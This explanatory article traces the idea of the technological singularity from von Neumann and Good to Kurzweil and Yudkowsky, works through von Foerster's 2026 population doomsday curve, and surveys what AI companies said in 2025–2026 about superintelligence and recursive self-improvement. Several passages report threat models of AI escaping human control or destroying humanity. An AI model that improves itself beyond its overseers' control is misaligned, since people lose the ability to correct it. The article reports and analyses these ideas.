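# The singularity as a goal of AI developers, and whether self-improving systems could gain abilities beyond their programmers' control

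## What "the singularity" means

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history after which machines, rather than people, drive technological change, and humans can no longer predict or control events. In most versions, it begins when a machine becomes better than its makers at designing machines. Since the 1950s, writers have used the word for several different ideas: a general acceleration of technology, a limit to what anyone can foresee, and a runaway process in which intelligent machines build more intelligent ones. In mathematics, the word has an older and stricter meaning, a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or an equation stops giving answers. A claim that the singularity is close, or that a company is trying to bring it about, is hard to assess without knowing which meaning the speaker intends.

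### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of the term is a second-hand report from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In 1958 he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing, about how accelerating technology seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. As Ulam recalled it, von Neumann gave no date and did not mention intelligent machines. Vinge (1993) quotes the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and adds that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress.

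In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

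Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, applied von Neumann's word "singularity" to the creation of the kind of machine Good had described. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The piece predicts that once humans create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) quotes this description but doubts the prediction.

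Ten years later, in the 1993 essay, Vinge put a date on it. He listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise: computers could "wake up", large networks could do so together with their users, people and computers could become so closely linked that the pair counts as superhuman, or biologists could improve the brain itself. The first three depend largely on hardware, which had improved along a steady curve for decades. On the strength of that trend he wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described what failure would look like. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate their own increasingly complex design work, and the world would have very powerful machines in which nothing ever woke up. In 2007 he gave a whole talk under the title *What If the Singularity Does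 NOT Happen?*

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecasts of when the singularity will happen. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He extrapolates from trends in technology. The encyclopedia on the discussion forum LessWrong lists Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), internet speed, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans as examples of these trends.

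Kurzweil expects sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity. Vinge expected the "Post-Human era" to begin within a month or two of the first superhuman mind, or perhaps within a day or two. They disagree more about the length of this interval than about when it starts, because they expect different things to happen once the machine exists.

### Three claims under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted these views of the singularity into three schools (Yudkowsky, 2007). He was annoyed that people kept mixing them up, and he gave each school a modest core claim and a strong one.

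Kurzweil's school of accelerating change holds that new technology helps produce more technology, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to how much is coming. The strong form of the claim is that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a given technology will arrive.

Vinge's school is called the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole, which no signal from inside can cross. It holds that human brains have produced every advance so far, and that a mind above the human level would make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a superhuman mind will do requires being at least as intelligent, just as predicting where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, will move requires playing chess at Deep Blue's level.

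Yudkowsky placed Good and himself in the intelligence explosion school. In this view, intelligence produces technology, so a technology that increases intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong version holds that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process goes far beyond human intelligence before it reaches physical limits.

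Yudkowsky mainly argued that the core claims support one another but the strong ones contradict one another. Someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099 is predicting what the event-horizon school calls unpredictable. That person also assumes, contrary to the explosion school, that progress will keep its old pace once transistors do the thinking instead of much slower neurons.

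Each idea can also be true without the others. Suppose that chips and gene sequencers improve by a steady percentage every year while human engineers do all the inventing. Change accelerates, but forecasters can predict it well by extending the exponential trend, and no machine designs its successor. Now suppose that after a century of slowing progress, one laboratory builds a mind well above the human level, and the next step up proves too hard for both people and the new mind. Nobody can predict what that mind will come up with, so there is an event horizon without accelerating change or an intelligence explosion.

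The explosion is the hardest of the three to separate from the others, since change would obviously be fast while it lasted. But it could happen without a long, smooth curve of progress leading up to it, because technology could advance slowly for decades before a program began to improve itself. It could also be partly predictable. A weak chess player cannot foresee Deep Blue's moves but can foresee that Deep Blue will win, and someone who knew a self-improving machine's goal might likewise foresee the outcome but none of the steps.

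Some of the confusion goes back to Vinge, whose 1993 essay contains all three ideas. It opens with the acceleration of technology, moves to machines that create more intelligent machines on ever shorter time scales, and then describes "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Yudkowsky called the event horizon the original meaning and credited Vinge with coining the word. But the von Neumann remark that Vinge quotes is older and closer to the idea of accelerating change.

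### Growth that reaches infinity

None of the three schools requires anything to become infinite. The mathematical sense still matters because only the stronger of two kinds of feedback produces a singularity in that strict sense.

Under exponential growth a quantity *N* grows in proportion to its own size:

dN/dt = aN, which gives N(t) = N₀e^(at)

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. If *N* doubles every ten years, it is about a thousand times larger after a century and a million times larger after two, but it is always finite and there is no date when the growth pattern changes. Vinge's phrase "an exponential runaway" is therefore imprecise.

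Under hyperbolic growth the growth rate itself rises with *N*. The simplest case is

dN/dt = aN², which gives N(t) = 1/(a(t₀ − t))

Here each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes ten years, the next takes five, then two and a half, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years, because 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … adds up to 20. In year 20 the formula requires division by zero, and that date, t₀, is the singularity.

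Growth is exponential if the exponent on the right-hand side is exactly 1, but reaches infinity at a finite date if the exponent is any higher. That date can be far off, about 1,400 years away with an exponent of 1.01 and an initial growth rate of 7 per cent a year. A small change in the assumed strength of the feedback is enough to create or remove it.

### The population curve that ended on 13 November 2026

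One such date has now passed. On 4 November 1960 the journal *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" by Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, and his co-authors Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Most populations slow down as they become crowded; fruit flies in a milk bottle level off. The three argued that humans are different because they communicate and form coalitions. More people means better cooperation against hunger and disease, so the growth rate should rise with the number of people. They wrote this as

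dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k), which gives N(t) = K/(t₀ − t)^k

and fitted the constants to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was

N(t) = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

with a margin of about five and a half years either way on the final date. The decimal .87 falls on 13 November. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the formula amounts to dividing 179 billion by the number of years left. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) describes the model as exponential, but an exponential model would have had no doomsday in it.

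Two years later, the demographer Harold Dorn wrote that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). The forecast held for about three decades. Its curve passes through 2.8 billion people in late 1960 and 5.6 billion in late 1993, and over that period it was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) says the population diverged from the curve around 1993, whereas Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says it was still above the curve in 1994. The gap then grew quickly, because the curve reaches 11 billion people by 2010 and more than 25 billion by 2020.

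According to StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations projections, there were 8.3 billion people on 1 July 2026. The formula gives about 480 billion for that day, nearly sixty times too many. Even if the final date is moved to the late end of the stated margin of error, in 2032, and the other constants are unchanged, the curve gives about 31 billion. The error in the growth rate is larger still. On the curve, the population should have been growing by 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 and by some 270 per cent a year in July 2026; the actual rate in 2026 was 0.83 per cent. Critics had also pointed out that a population cannot double in less time than a pregnancy takes. Each doubling on the curve takes half of the time left before the final date, so the model passed that limit about eighteen months before that date, in the spring of 2025.

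Population growth began to slow almost as soon as the paper appeared. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen puts the highest growth rate in human history in the early 1960s, and 24ur's *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026* reports his view that von Foerster described the pattern correctly just as it was ending. Women had four children on average in the mid-1970s and have about 2.2 today, according to WNOZ's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) projects a peak of around 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s, followed by a slow decline.

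The equation fitted two thousand years of data with a typical error of 7 per cent, but it missed a turn that was already under way. It described a loop in which more people led to better technology and better technology led to more people. Technology kept improving, and food supply by and large kept up, as von Foerster and his co-authors had expected. But people who could have raised more children chose to have fewer, and the formula had no term for that choice. The co-authors did, however, propose cutting the birth rate to about half, and it now stands slightly below half its 1960 level. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, even MacEachern, the historian who went through von Foerster's papers, is unsure whether they meant the doomsday as a warning, a satire or a mathematical trick.

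The date was also less certain than "Friday, 13 November" suggests. *End of the world in 2026?*, on the physics site Mokslas plius, shows that a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well if the exponent *k* is raised from 0.99 to 1.17. The physicist Victor Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, used data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that growth was exponential at first and became hyperbolic only around 1700, with a singularity in 2030. These two fits put the singularity about seventy years apart. A hyperbola is fairly flat far from its singularity, so data from that part give little information about when the singularity occurs.

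On Yakovenko's reading, hyperbolic population growth was real for more than two centuries and transformed the world while it lasted. Someone in 1960 who ignored the infinity and used the curve to forecast only the next thirty years would have done well. The equation stops describing anything at the point where its value becomes infinite, and long before that point it is more useful to know which link in the loop will weaken first. Anyone who extends a curve of AI progress faces the same problem, with machine ability in place of population.

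### Models, agents and general intelligence

An AI *model* is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output, such as the next word. Unlike von Foerster's short equation, it has a very large number of adjustable values, often many billions, called weights. *Training* sets the weights. Developers choose the data and an objective, and a computer then makes many small corrections to the weights, each meant to bring the output closer to the objective. Typical objectives, according to Klainerman, are predicting the next fragment of text, minimising an error, and earning rewards while avoiding penalties. Engineers write the program that does the training, but not the weights themselves.

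An *agent* is a model combined with software that lets it take many steps towards a goal. For example, it might run a program, read the error message, change the code and try again. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A high score shows that a system can do those tasks under the test conditions, but not how well it would do ordinary work.

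*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable person. Definitions differ on whether to compare the system with a typical adult or an expert, and on whether physical work counts. *Superintelligence* means a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Both terms require breadth, so AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, is neither an AGI nor a superintelligence, even though it plays those games far better than its engineers.

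Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. He called a mind like ours that ran much faster "weakly superhuman". He doubted that speed was the important part, because a dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time might never reach a single human insight. A strongly superhuman mind would differ in the quality of its thought. By these definitions, an AGI running on fast computers would already be weakly superhuman, but not yet strongly superhuman. The intelligence explosion is the claim that the weak kind would quickly lead to the strong kind, and a person can expect AGI soon without believing it.

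## How the singularity became a goal

Vinge, Good and Kurzweil mostly asked whether and when machines would overtake people. Around 2000, a small group of enthusiasts began to treat the event as a project, with a plan and a target date. Their position, called singularitarianism, is that a singularity is possible, that it would be good if people guided it well, and that people should work to bring it about. "Singularity" here means the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, regardless of how quickly later events unfold.

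Mark Plus, a member of the Extropian movement of technological optimists, coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept of a singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) narrowed the term to "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". He offered a rough scale on which helping when an occasion arises scores 25 per cent, looking for occasions scores 50, and planning and creating them scores 80. He excluded anyone who wanted a private singularity, such as a woman who hopes to upload her own mind first and leave everyone else behind, because such a person is unwilling to share the fate of the majority.

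Forecasting a singularity is different from making it a goal. A person can expect one in 2045 and do nothing about it. Others fear a singularity, which can lead them to try to stop the work or to do it before someone more careless does. Fear can also coexist with enthusiasm. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* predicts that AGI will be hard to control, yet its writer prints "singularitarian" on his business card. Common usage doesn't distinguish these attitudes. According to the Alignment Forum's entry on "singularitarian", Kurzweil adopted the word for his own, different vision, and some people apply it to anyone who predicts a singularity.

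### A plan with a deadline

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed reaching the singularity by building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but repeatedly redesigns itself, using the intelligence it gains each time, until it passes the human level. His target was 2010, and preferably 2005. He chose these dates as deadlines rather than as the most likely dates, because he expected nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) to make possible a war that would kill everyone, and he wanted a greater-than-human mind in place in time to prevent it.

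Under the plan, the organisation would begin with one or two full-time developers and apply for grants. Yudkowsky hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually provide most of the funding. He also wanted the movement to resist attempts to regulate AI, and to evade the regulations if they passed.

In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, he gave its long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching the seed AI.

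The Institute never built one, and it turned to safety gradually. Yudkowsky had once been sure that a superintelligent mind would also be super-ethical. In the 2001 revision of the *Principles* he still thought this probable, but he no longer claimed to know whether such ethics would seem kind to humans, and he allowed that a superintelligence might break people up for their atoms. The announcement of the Institute's charitable status already listed "Friendly AI", the design of benevolent goals, alongside its plan to build the machine. At that stage the Institute treated safety as a requirement the machine had to meet. Yudkowsky later declared everything he had written in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". By 2011 the Singularity Institute was presenting itself as a research organisation on the risks of AI, and in 2013 it changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,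 or MIRI.

### From the Summits to the laboratories

The Institute reached the technology industry mainly through the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference it ran from 2006 to 2012. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook, was one of the Institute's early donors, according to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, a post on LessWrong. Yudkowsky had found at least one of the Silicon Valley millionaires he was looking for. Thiel's reasons for donating are less clear. According to the same post, he also funded anti-ageing research and seasteading, the attempt to found settlements at sea. Someone who backs that many long shots does not necessarily believe in each of them.

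DeepMind, the London laboratory that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started in 2010, is the best-documented connection. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on "machine super intelligence", and according to Wikipedia's *Shane Legg*, he won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He and Hassabis both spoke at the 2010 Summit. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), retelling a *New York Times* report, says Hassabis won Thiel's first investment after a party at Thiel's home, where he opened the conversation by talking about chess and the tension between the bishop and the knight.

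When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, Thiel's Founders Fund held 4,490,487 of its 16,406,358 shares, or 27 per cent, according to company filings reported by the news site Pulse. Hassabis held 21 per cent. Pulse's headline claim that the fund owned more than the co-founders is true of each of them individually, but the three together held 31 per cent. At the reported price of $600 million, the fund's stake was worth about $164 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to work on AI risk, invested in later rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent. These figures show that people from the Summit's circle supplied early money, but not why they did so, since venture funds exist to make a profit.

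Google had hired Kurzweil at the end of 2012 as a director of engineering, to work on machine learning and language. The appointment is some evidence of Google's purpose, because Larry Page, then the chief executive, recruited Kurzweil knowing his views. But the evidence is fairly weak, since Kurzweil was also a distinguished inventor in text and speech recognition, and a company could hire him for that expertise without accepting his predicted dates for the end of the human era.

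Thiel, Elon Musk and Sam Altman were among the backers who pledged money to OpenAI when it was founded as a non-profit in December 2015. In May of that year, Altman had written to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. The email came out later in Musk's lawsuit against the company. Altman argued from danger and rivalry, not from hope of a singularity, but he assumed that enormously powerful machines were coming, which was still a minority view in 2015. In a Twitter post in February 2023, he credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. The compliment was partly a tease, because Yudkowsky was by then known for predicting that AI would end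 in disaster. It is still more direct evidence of Yudkowsky's influence than any shareholding, because Altman took part in founding OpenAI.

### The TESCREAL argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have made these connections part of a general theory. Their paper "The TESCREAL bundle" came out in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. The acronym covers seven movements: transhumanism, which wants technology to enhance human beings; extropianism and cosmism, which look forward to posthuman minds spreading through space; singularitarianism; rationalism, the community around Yudkowsky that studies how to reason better; effective altruism, which tries to do the most good on the evidence; and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. The argument has this shape:

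1. The seven movements are one family, and its members share a vision of a utopia that advanced technology, above all AGI, will deliver.
2. People who hold this vision founded the leading AI laboratories, funded them and run them.
3. The race to build AGI therefore expresses the vision.

Gebru and Torres add that the vision descends from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that the old prejudices survive in the effort to build AGI and harm marginalised groups. They conclude that researchers should work on defined tasks for which they can write safety protocols. This recommendation does not depend on the history, because the argument for it, as Jaiswal (2025) summarises it in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, is that nobody can build a system safely if its uses are undefined.

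Most critics attack the grouping. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, Brennan objects that Torres writes as if anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas accepts them all, even though many effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in becoming posthuman. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. Brennan does concede that people on opposite sides of the AI debate share some beliefs. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay it are responsible for deaths. Yet both believe that human minds are not special, that the future will get very strange very soon, that AI will do much to decide its course, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant.

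The comparison with Republicans and Democrats helps Gebru and Torres less than it may seem to, because the two parties share a belief in elections but try to defeat each other in them. Shared assumptions can explain why Andreessen and Yudkowsky both think AI matters more than almost anything else, but the argument holds only if they also want the same thing done.

The claim about founders and funders has better support, at least for the early years. DeepMind's investors are one example. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, is a stronger one. Tallinn led its first large funding round, and the next drew about $500 million from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist. The claim is also narrower than its critics sometimes make it. Globaia, a science-communication group that has turned the paper into a dataset, cautions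 that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies, and that the paper is about what drives the race. Brennan also says that many AI workers have never heard of any of them. Both observations are compatible with the theory, because a few founders and investors can set a laboratory's goal without the engineers sharing their reasons.

The step from there to the AGI race is the weakest. Torres's later encyclopedia entry, *TESCREAL*, dates the movement to the early 1990s, with older roots, and describes the race as having emerged from it. But the founders of AI research already wanted a generally intelligent machine in the 1950s, and Good published his argument about the ultraintelligent machine in 1965. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on AI, complains that the theory leaves out the many strands of AI's history that do not fit it.

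A simpler explanation is that companies build AGI because they expect to make money from it. Cases where vision and profit would have led to different decisions can help us choose between the two explanations. In 2010, a laboratory devoted to general intelligence had no product and hardly any prospect of one, and a founder who only wanted to be rich had easier options. Belief explains that choice better than profit does. Profit better explains the behavior of the large technology companies that entered once language models began to sell. They would have reason to spend heavily on a profitable technology that their rivals were also developing, even if nobody on their boards had heard of a singularity. Some critics of the industry go further and treat the ideologies as a symptom of how it works rather than the source of the harm. The limited evidence fits a mixed account in which believers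 started the race and competition enlarged it.

The idea's roots in eugenics may help explain why people believe it, and if they would believe it whatever the facts were, their confidence is poor evidence for it. But those roots cannot show that the idea is false, because whether a machine could design a better machine does not depend on who first asked the question.

### The movement against its own goal

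MIRI set out to implement the singularity and now campaigns to prevent superintelligence, so the movement can't easily be treated as having a single aim. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, because nobody knows how to give it goals that include keeping people alive. They want governments to ban its development by treaty. In 2000, Yudkowsky wanted to be ready to evade regulation. He has since supported, in principle, a treaty that would allow military strikes on countries that keep developing AI, including nuclear powers.

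He still thinks that superintelligence is possible and that it would decide everything that comes after. He is still a singularitarian under the definition Brennan gives in explaining the acronym, which includes anyone who expects superhuman intelligence. But his own 2000 definition required working for it, and by that definition he has left the movement, at least as far as any machine that today's laboratories could build is concerned. A critic who uses the wide definition to count the movement's members and the narrow one to describe their goals will overstate how united they are.

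Gebru and Torres hold that those who promise paradise and those who warn of extinction promote the same belief in an all-important AGI, and that the warnings have served as a reason to build it, on the grounds that someone responsible must build it first. That describes Altman's email to Musk rather well, but not MIRI, which wants nobody to build it. The same vision can lead one believer to found a laboratory and another to demand its closure, and the difference must depend largely on how far each trusts people to control the machine. Critics of the vision can also hold policy positions similar to those of some believers. By Brennan's account, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is closer to Yudkowsky's position than to that of any company racing to build AGI.

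MIRI's earlier influence outlasted its change of mind. For years its staff told rich and capable people that superintelligence was achievable and that whoever built it first would determine the future. They increasingly meant this as a warning, but some listeners concluded that they should build it themselves.

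## What developers and funders say they are building now

In 2010 only a small circle of people talked about building machines smarter than humans. By 2026 the heads of several of the largest technology companies did so in public, so we can look at what they say they want instead of inferring their goals from conference attendance.

People who say that developers and their funders are seeking abilities beyond human reach often combine four claims that need separate evidence: that these groups want to build superintelligence, that they want to build AI that builds AI, that they commit money and staff to those aims, and that they want systems nobody can control. A company could spend billions on a superintelligence while doing everything it can to keep the system under control.

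It also matters whether a company aims at an outcome, expects it, accepts the risk of it or advertises it. A drug company that aims to cure a disease may expect some patients to feel sick, accept a small risk of liver damage, and advertise the cure before the trials are over. AI executives often mix these in a single speech or essay, so a short quotation can make a forecast look like a plan.

### Superintelligence as a goal

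OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has stated the goal most plainly. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post from June 2025, he called OpenAI "before anything else" a "superintelligence research company". He also wrote that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence and that the least likely part of the work was already done. That autumn, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, forecast that deep learning systems, the kind in use today, might be "less than a decade away from superintelligence", according to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*.

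Altman never defined superintelligence in the post, and his descriptions of it are inconsistent. Some passages make it sound like a public utility that is cheap, personalised, available to everyone, and limited only by the ideas people bring to it. He joked that "the idea guys", people in the start-up world who have ideas but need someone else to build them, would soon be the ones to succeed. But having good ideas is intellectual work, so a superintelligence would not need ours. Only his more ambitious scenarios seem to require superintelligence in the usual sense. In these, he imagined doing a decade's research in a month, or solving high-energy physics one year and starting to colonise space the next.

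Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published an essay called "Personal Superintelligence" in July 2025. He promised an assistant that would help each person pursue their own goals, and contrasted it with plans to automate all valuable work centrally. He also wrote that "we have begun to see glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", a line quoted by the blogger prinz (2026) in *The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff*. A month before the essay, Zuckerberg had put Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, in charge of a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Wang took the job after co-writing a paper that spring, "Superintelligence Strategy", which warned that AI research running at machine speed could escape human control.

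Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, now runs Microsoft's AI division. In November 2025 he announced that it would pursue "humanist superintelligence", by which he meant very capable systems that stay within set limits and work for people, often in one field such as medicine. He rejected building an unbounded, highly autonomous system. Former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company said in its founding statement that it had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence".

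In *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark mostly describe a trend. They write that full recursive self-improvement is "not inevitable" but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Anthropic is forecasting something that depends partly on its own decisions. The essay opens with the statement that the company is handing over a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which is one such decision.

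### AI that builds AI

OpenAI has set dates for this goal. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reproduces the post in which Altman announced them. By September 2026 the company wanted an "automated AI research intern" running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. By March 2028 it wanted "a true automated AI researcher". Altman added, "We may totally fail at this goal", which shows that he was describing something he wanted and not just something he expected. A dated target is also better evidence of an aim than a remark about the future, because the company can visibly miss it.

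The automated AI researcher is a machine, which Pachocki explained was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports. The Decoder describes the 2028 version as fully autonomous and able to run independent research projects. According to The Information, a system that could do research to improve itself had long been the "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI before they set dates for it.

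When someone asked Altman in October 2025 when AGI would arrive, he said the term had become "hugely overloaded". He preferred to build the automated researcher and "define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. This target is more concrete than AGI, since research projects have results that other people can inspect, but it also lets OpenAI both set the criteria for success and judge whether it has met them.

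In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had met its first goal, an automated research intern. It defined the intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (Engadget, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI relied on its own metrics, and that the 2028 system is supposed to set its own research questions. That would be a big change, because someone has to give the intern a question worth answering. As of October 2026, no system that a company had disclosed set its own research agenda or designed its own successors, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute RAND.

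Anthropic describes the same gap. Favaro and Clark write that Claude, the company's model, can match or beat skilled people at running an experiment someone else has specified, but is still far behind them at choosing what to work on. They define recursive self-improvement as the point where an AI can design and develop its successor entirely by itself. In late November, Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) listed a TechCrunch headline in which Anthropic "warns" it is "very close" to this. According to deeptechstars' *Recursive self-improvement, explained*, Clark has put the odds at 30 per cent by the end of 2027 and above 60 per cent by the end of 2028.

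The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some other companies use the term loosely, for any case where AI helps improve models, while others reserve it for a process that runs without people. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the newspaper that the looser kind had been going on for years, because researchers use one generation of models to write code for the next. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* gives two examples from 2025. Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that improves algorithms, including some for training the models it runs on. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that GPT-5 "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop", in which an older model helps generate training data for a newer one.

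A company's claim to be working on recursive self-improvement may therefore mean very little, because the loose definition includes any laboratory whose engineers use last year's model to find bugs, and almost any modern software firm that trains models. OpenAI's 2028 target is far closer to the strict definition.

Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* claims that agents that build the next versions of themselves are a public milestone "of every frontier AI lab", meaning every company with the most advanced models. That is clearly true of OpenAI, but the evidence from Meta is mixed. In his newsletter, Clark describes a paper in which Meta researchers call the attempt to reach superintelligence through self-improving AI "fraught with danger for humankind". They would rather build "co-improving" AI, which gets better at doing research together with people. They share Zuckerberg's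 goal of superintelligence but reject self-improvement, the method whose first signs he had presented as good news. Meta employs people who disagree about what it should build, so its chief executive's essay is an imperfect guide to its work.

### Where the money and staff go

The clearest cases are start-ups that have no other product. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion within three months of its founding, and by April 2025 investors valued it at $32 billion, although it had no product and planned none before superintelligence. In July 2026, Schlak (2026) reported in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, an article in the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, that companies expecting a breakthrough in self-optimising AI were raising hundreds of millions. The start-up Recursive Superintelligence is among the firms that deeptechstars lists as explicitly aiming at self-improvement.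 Ricursive Intelligence, which raised $300 million in January 2026, works on hardware. Its founders want AI to design better chips, which would then be used to train better AI.

SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, is the funder whose purpose is easiest to establish, because its founder, Masayoshi Son, often states it publicly. He told shareholders in June 2024 that he believed he was born to bring about artificial superintelligence, which he described as ten thousand times smarter than a human. The following spring, SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. Few other funders talk like this, and investment alone, such as Thiel's early investment in DeepMind, is not evidence that a funder shares the goal.

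It is much harder to tell from the large laboratories' budgets what the spending is for. OpenAI announced its automated researcher alongside a plan to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing power, but the same chips can be used to serve customers and to run experiments. Altman also presented the company as resting on research, product and infrastructure, and his product goal was a "personal AGI" that would help people at work and at home, as The Decoder reports. Sarma and colleagues note that no company systematically reports how much of its research AI has taken over, or how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs. OpenAI has published one partial figure, which is that in mid-August 2026 its research staff used 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every human workday. This shows that the company uses agents for research, though a day of agent work may be worth much less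 than a day of human work.

One way to separate the goals is to ask whether a company sells access to its best model, which brings in revenue, or keeps it private, which saves computing power for research and denies rivals a useful tool. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, put roughly this question to researchers in August and September 2025. In 12 of the 25 interviews, people said companies would hold back models capable of AI research to protect their lead. In ten, they mentioned the shortage of computing power, and a former employee of a leading laboratory guessed that $100,000 of computing power might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries.

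But people also brought up financial pressure to release the models in ten of the interviews. A start-up founder thought that researchers overrate the chance of secrecy, because laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must show investors growing revenue. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release and six said it would depend. (The abstract gives a higher count of 17 out of 25 for a similar expectation, which does not match the breakdown in the body of the paper.)

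A year later, METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks investigating research inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic had not released the models that sped up its work the most. This seems to match what the ten participants expected, but there may be another explanation. Anthropic finished training three of these models only between July and October, and METR published its report on 5 November, so some of them may still have been waiting for safety tests.

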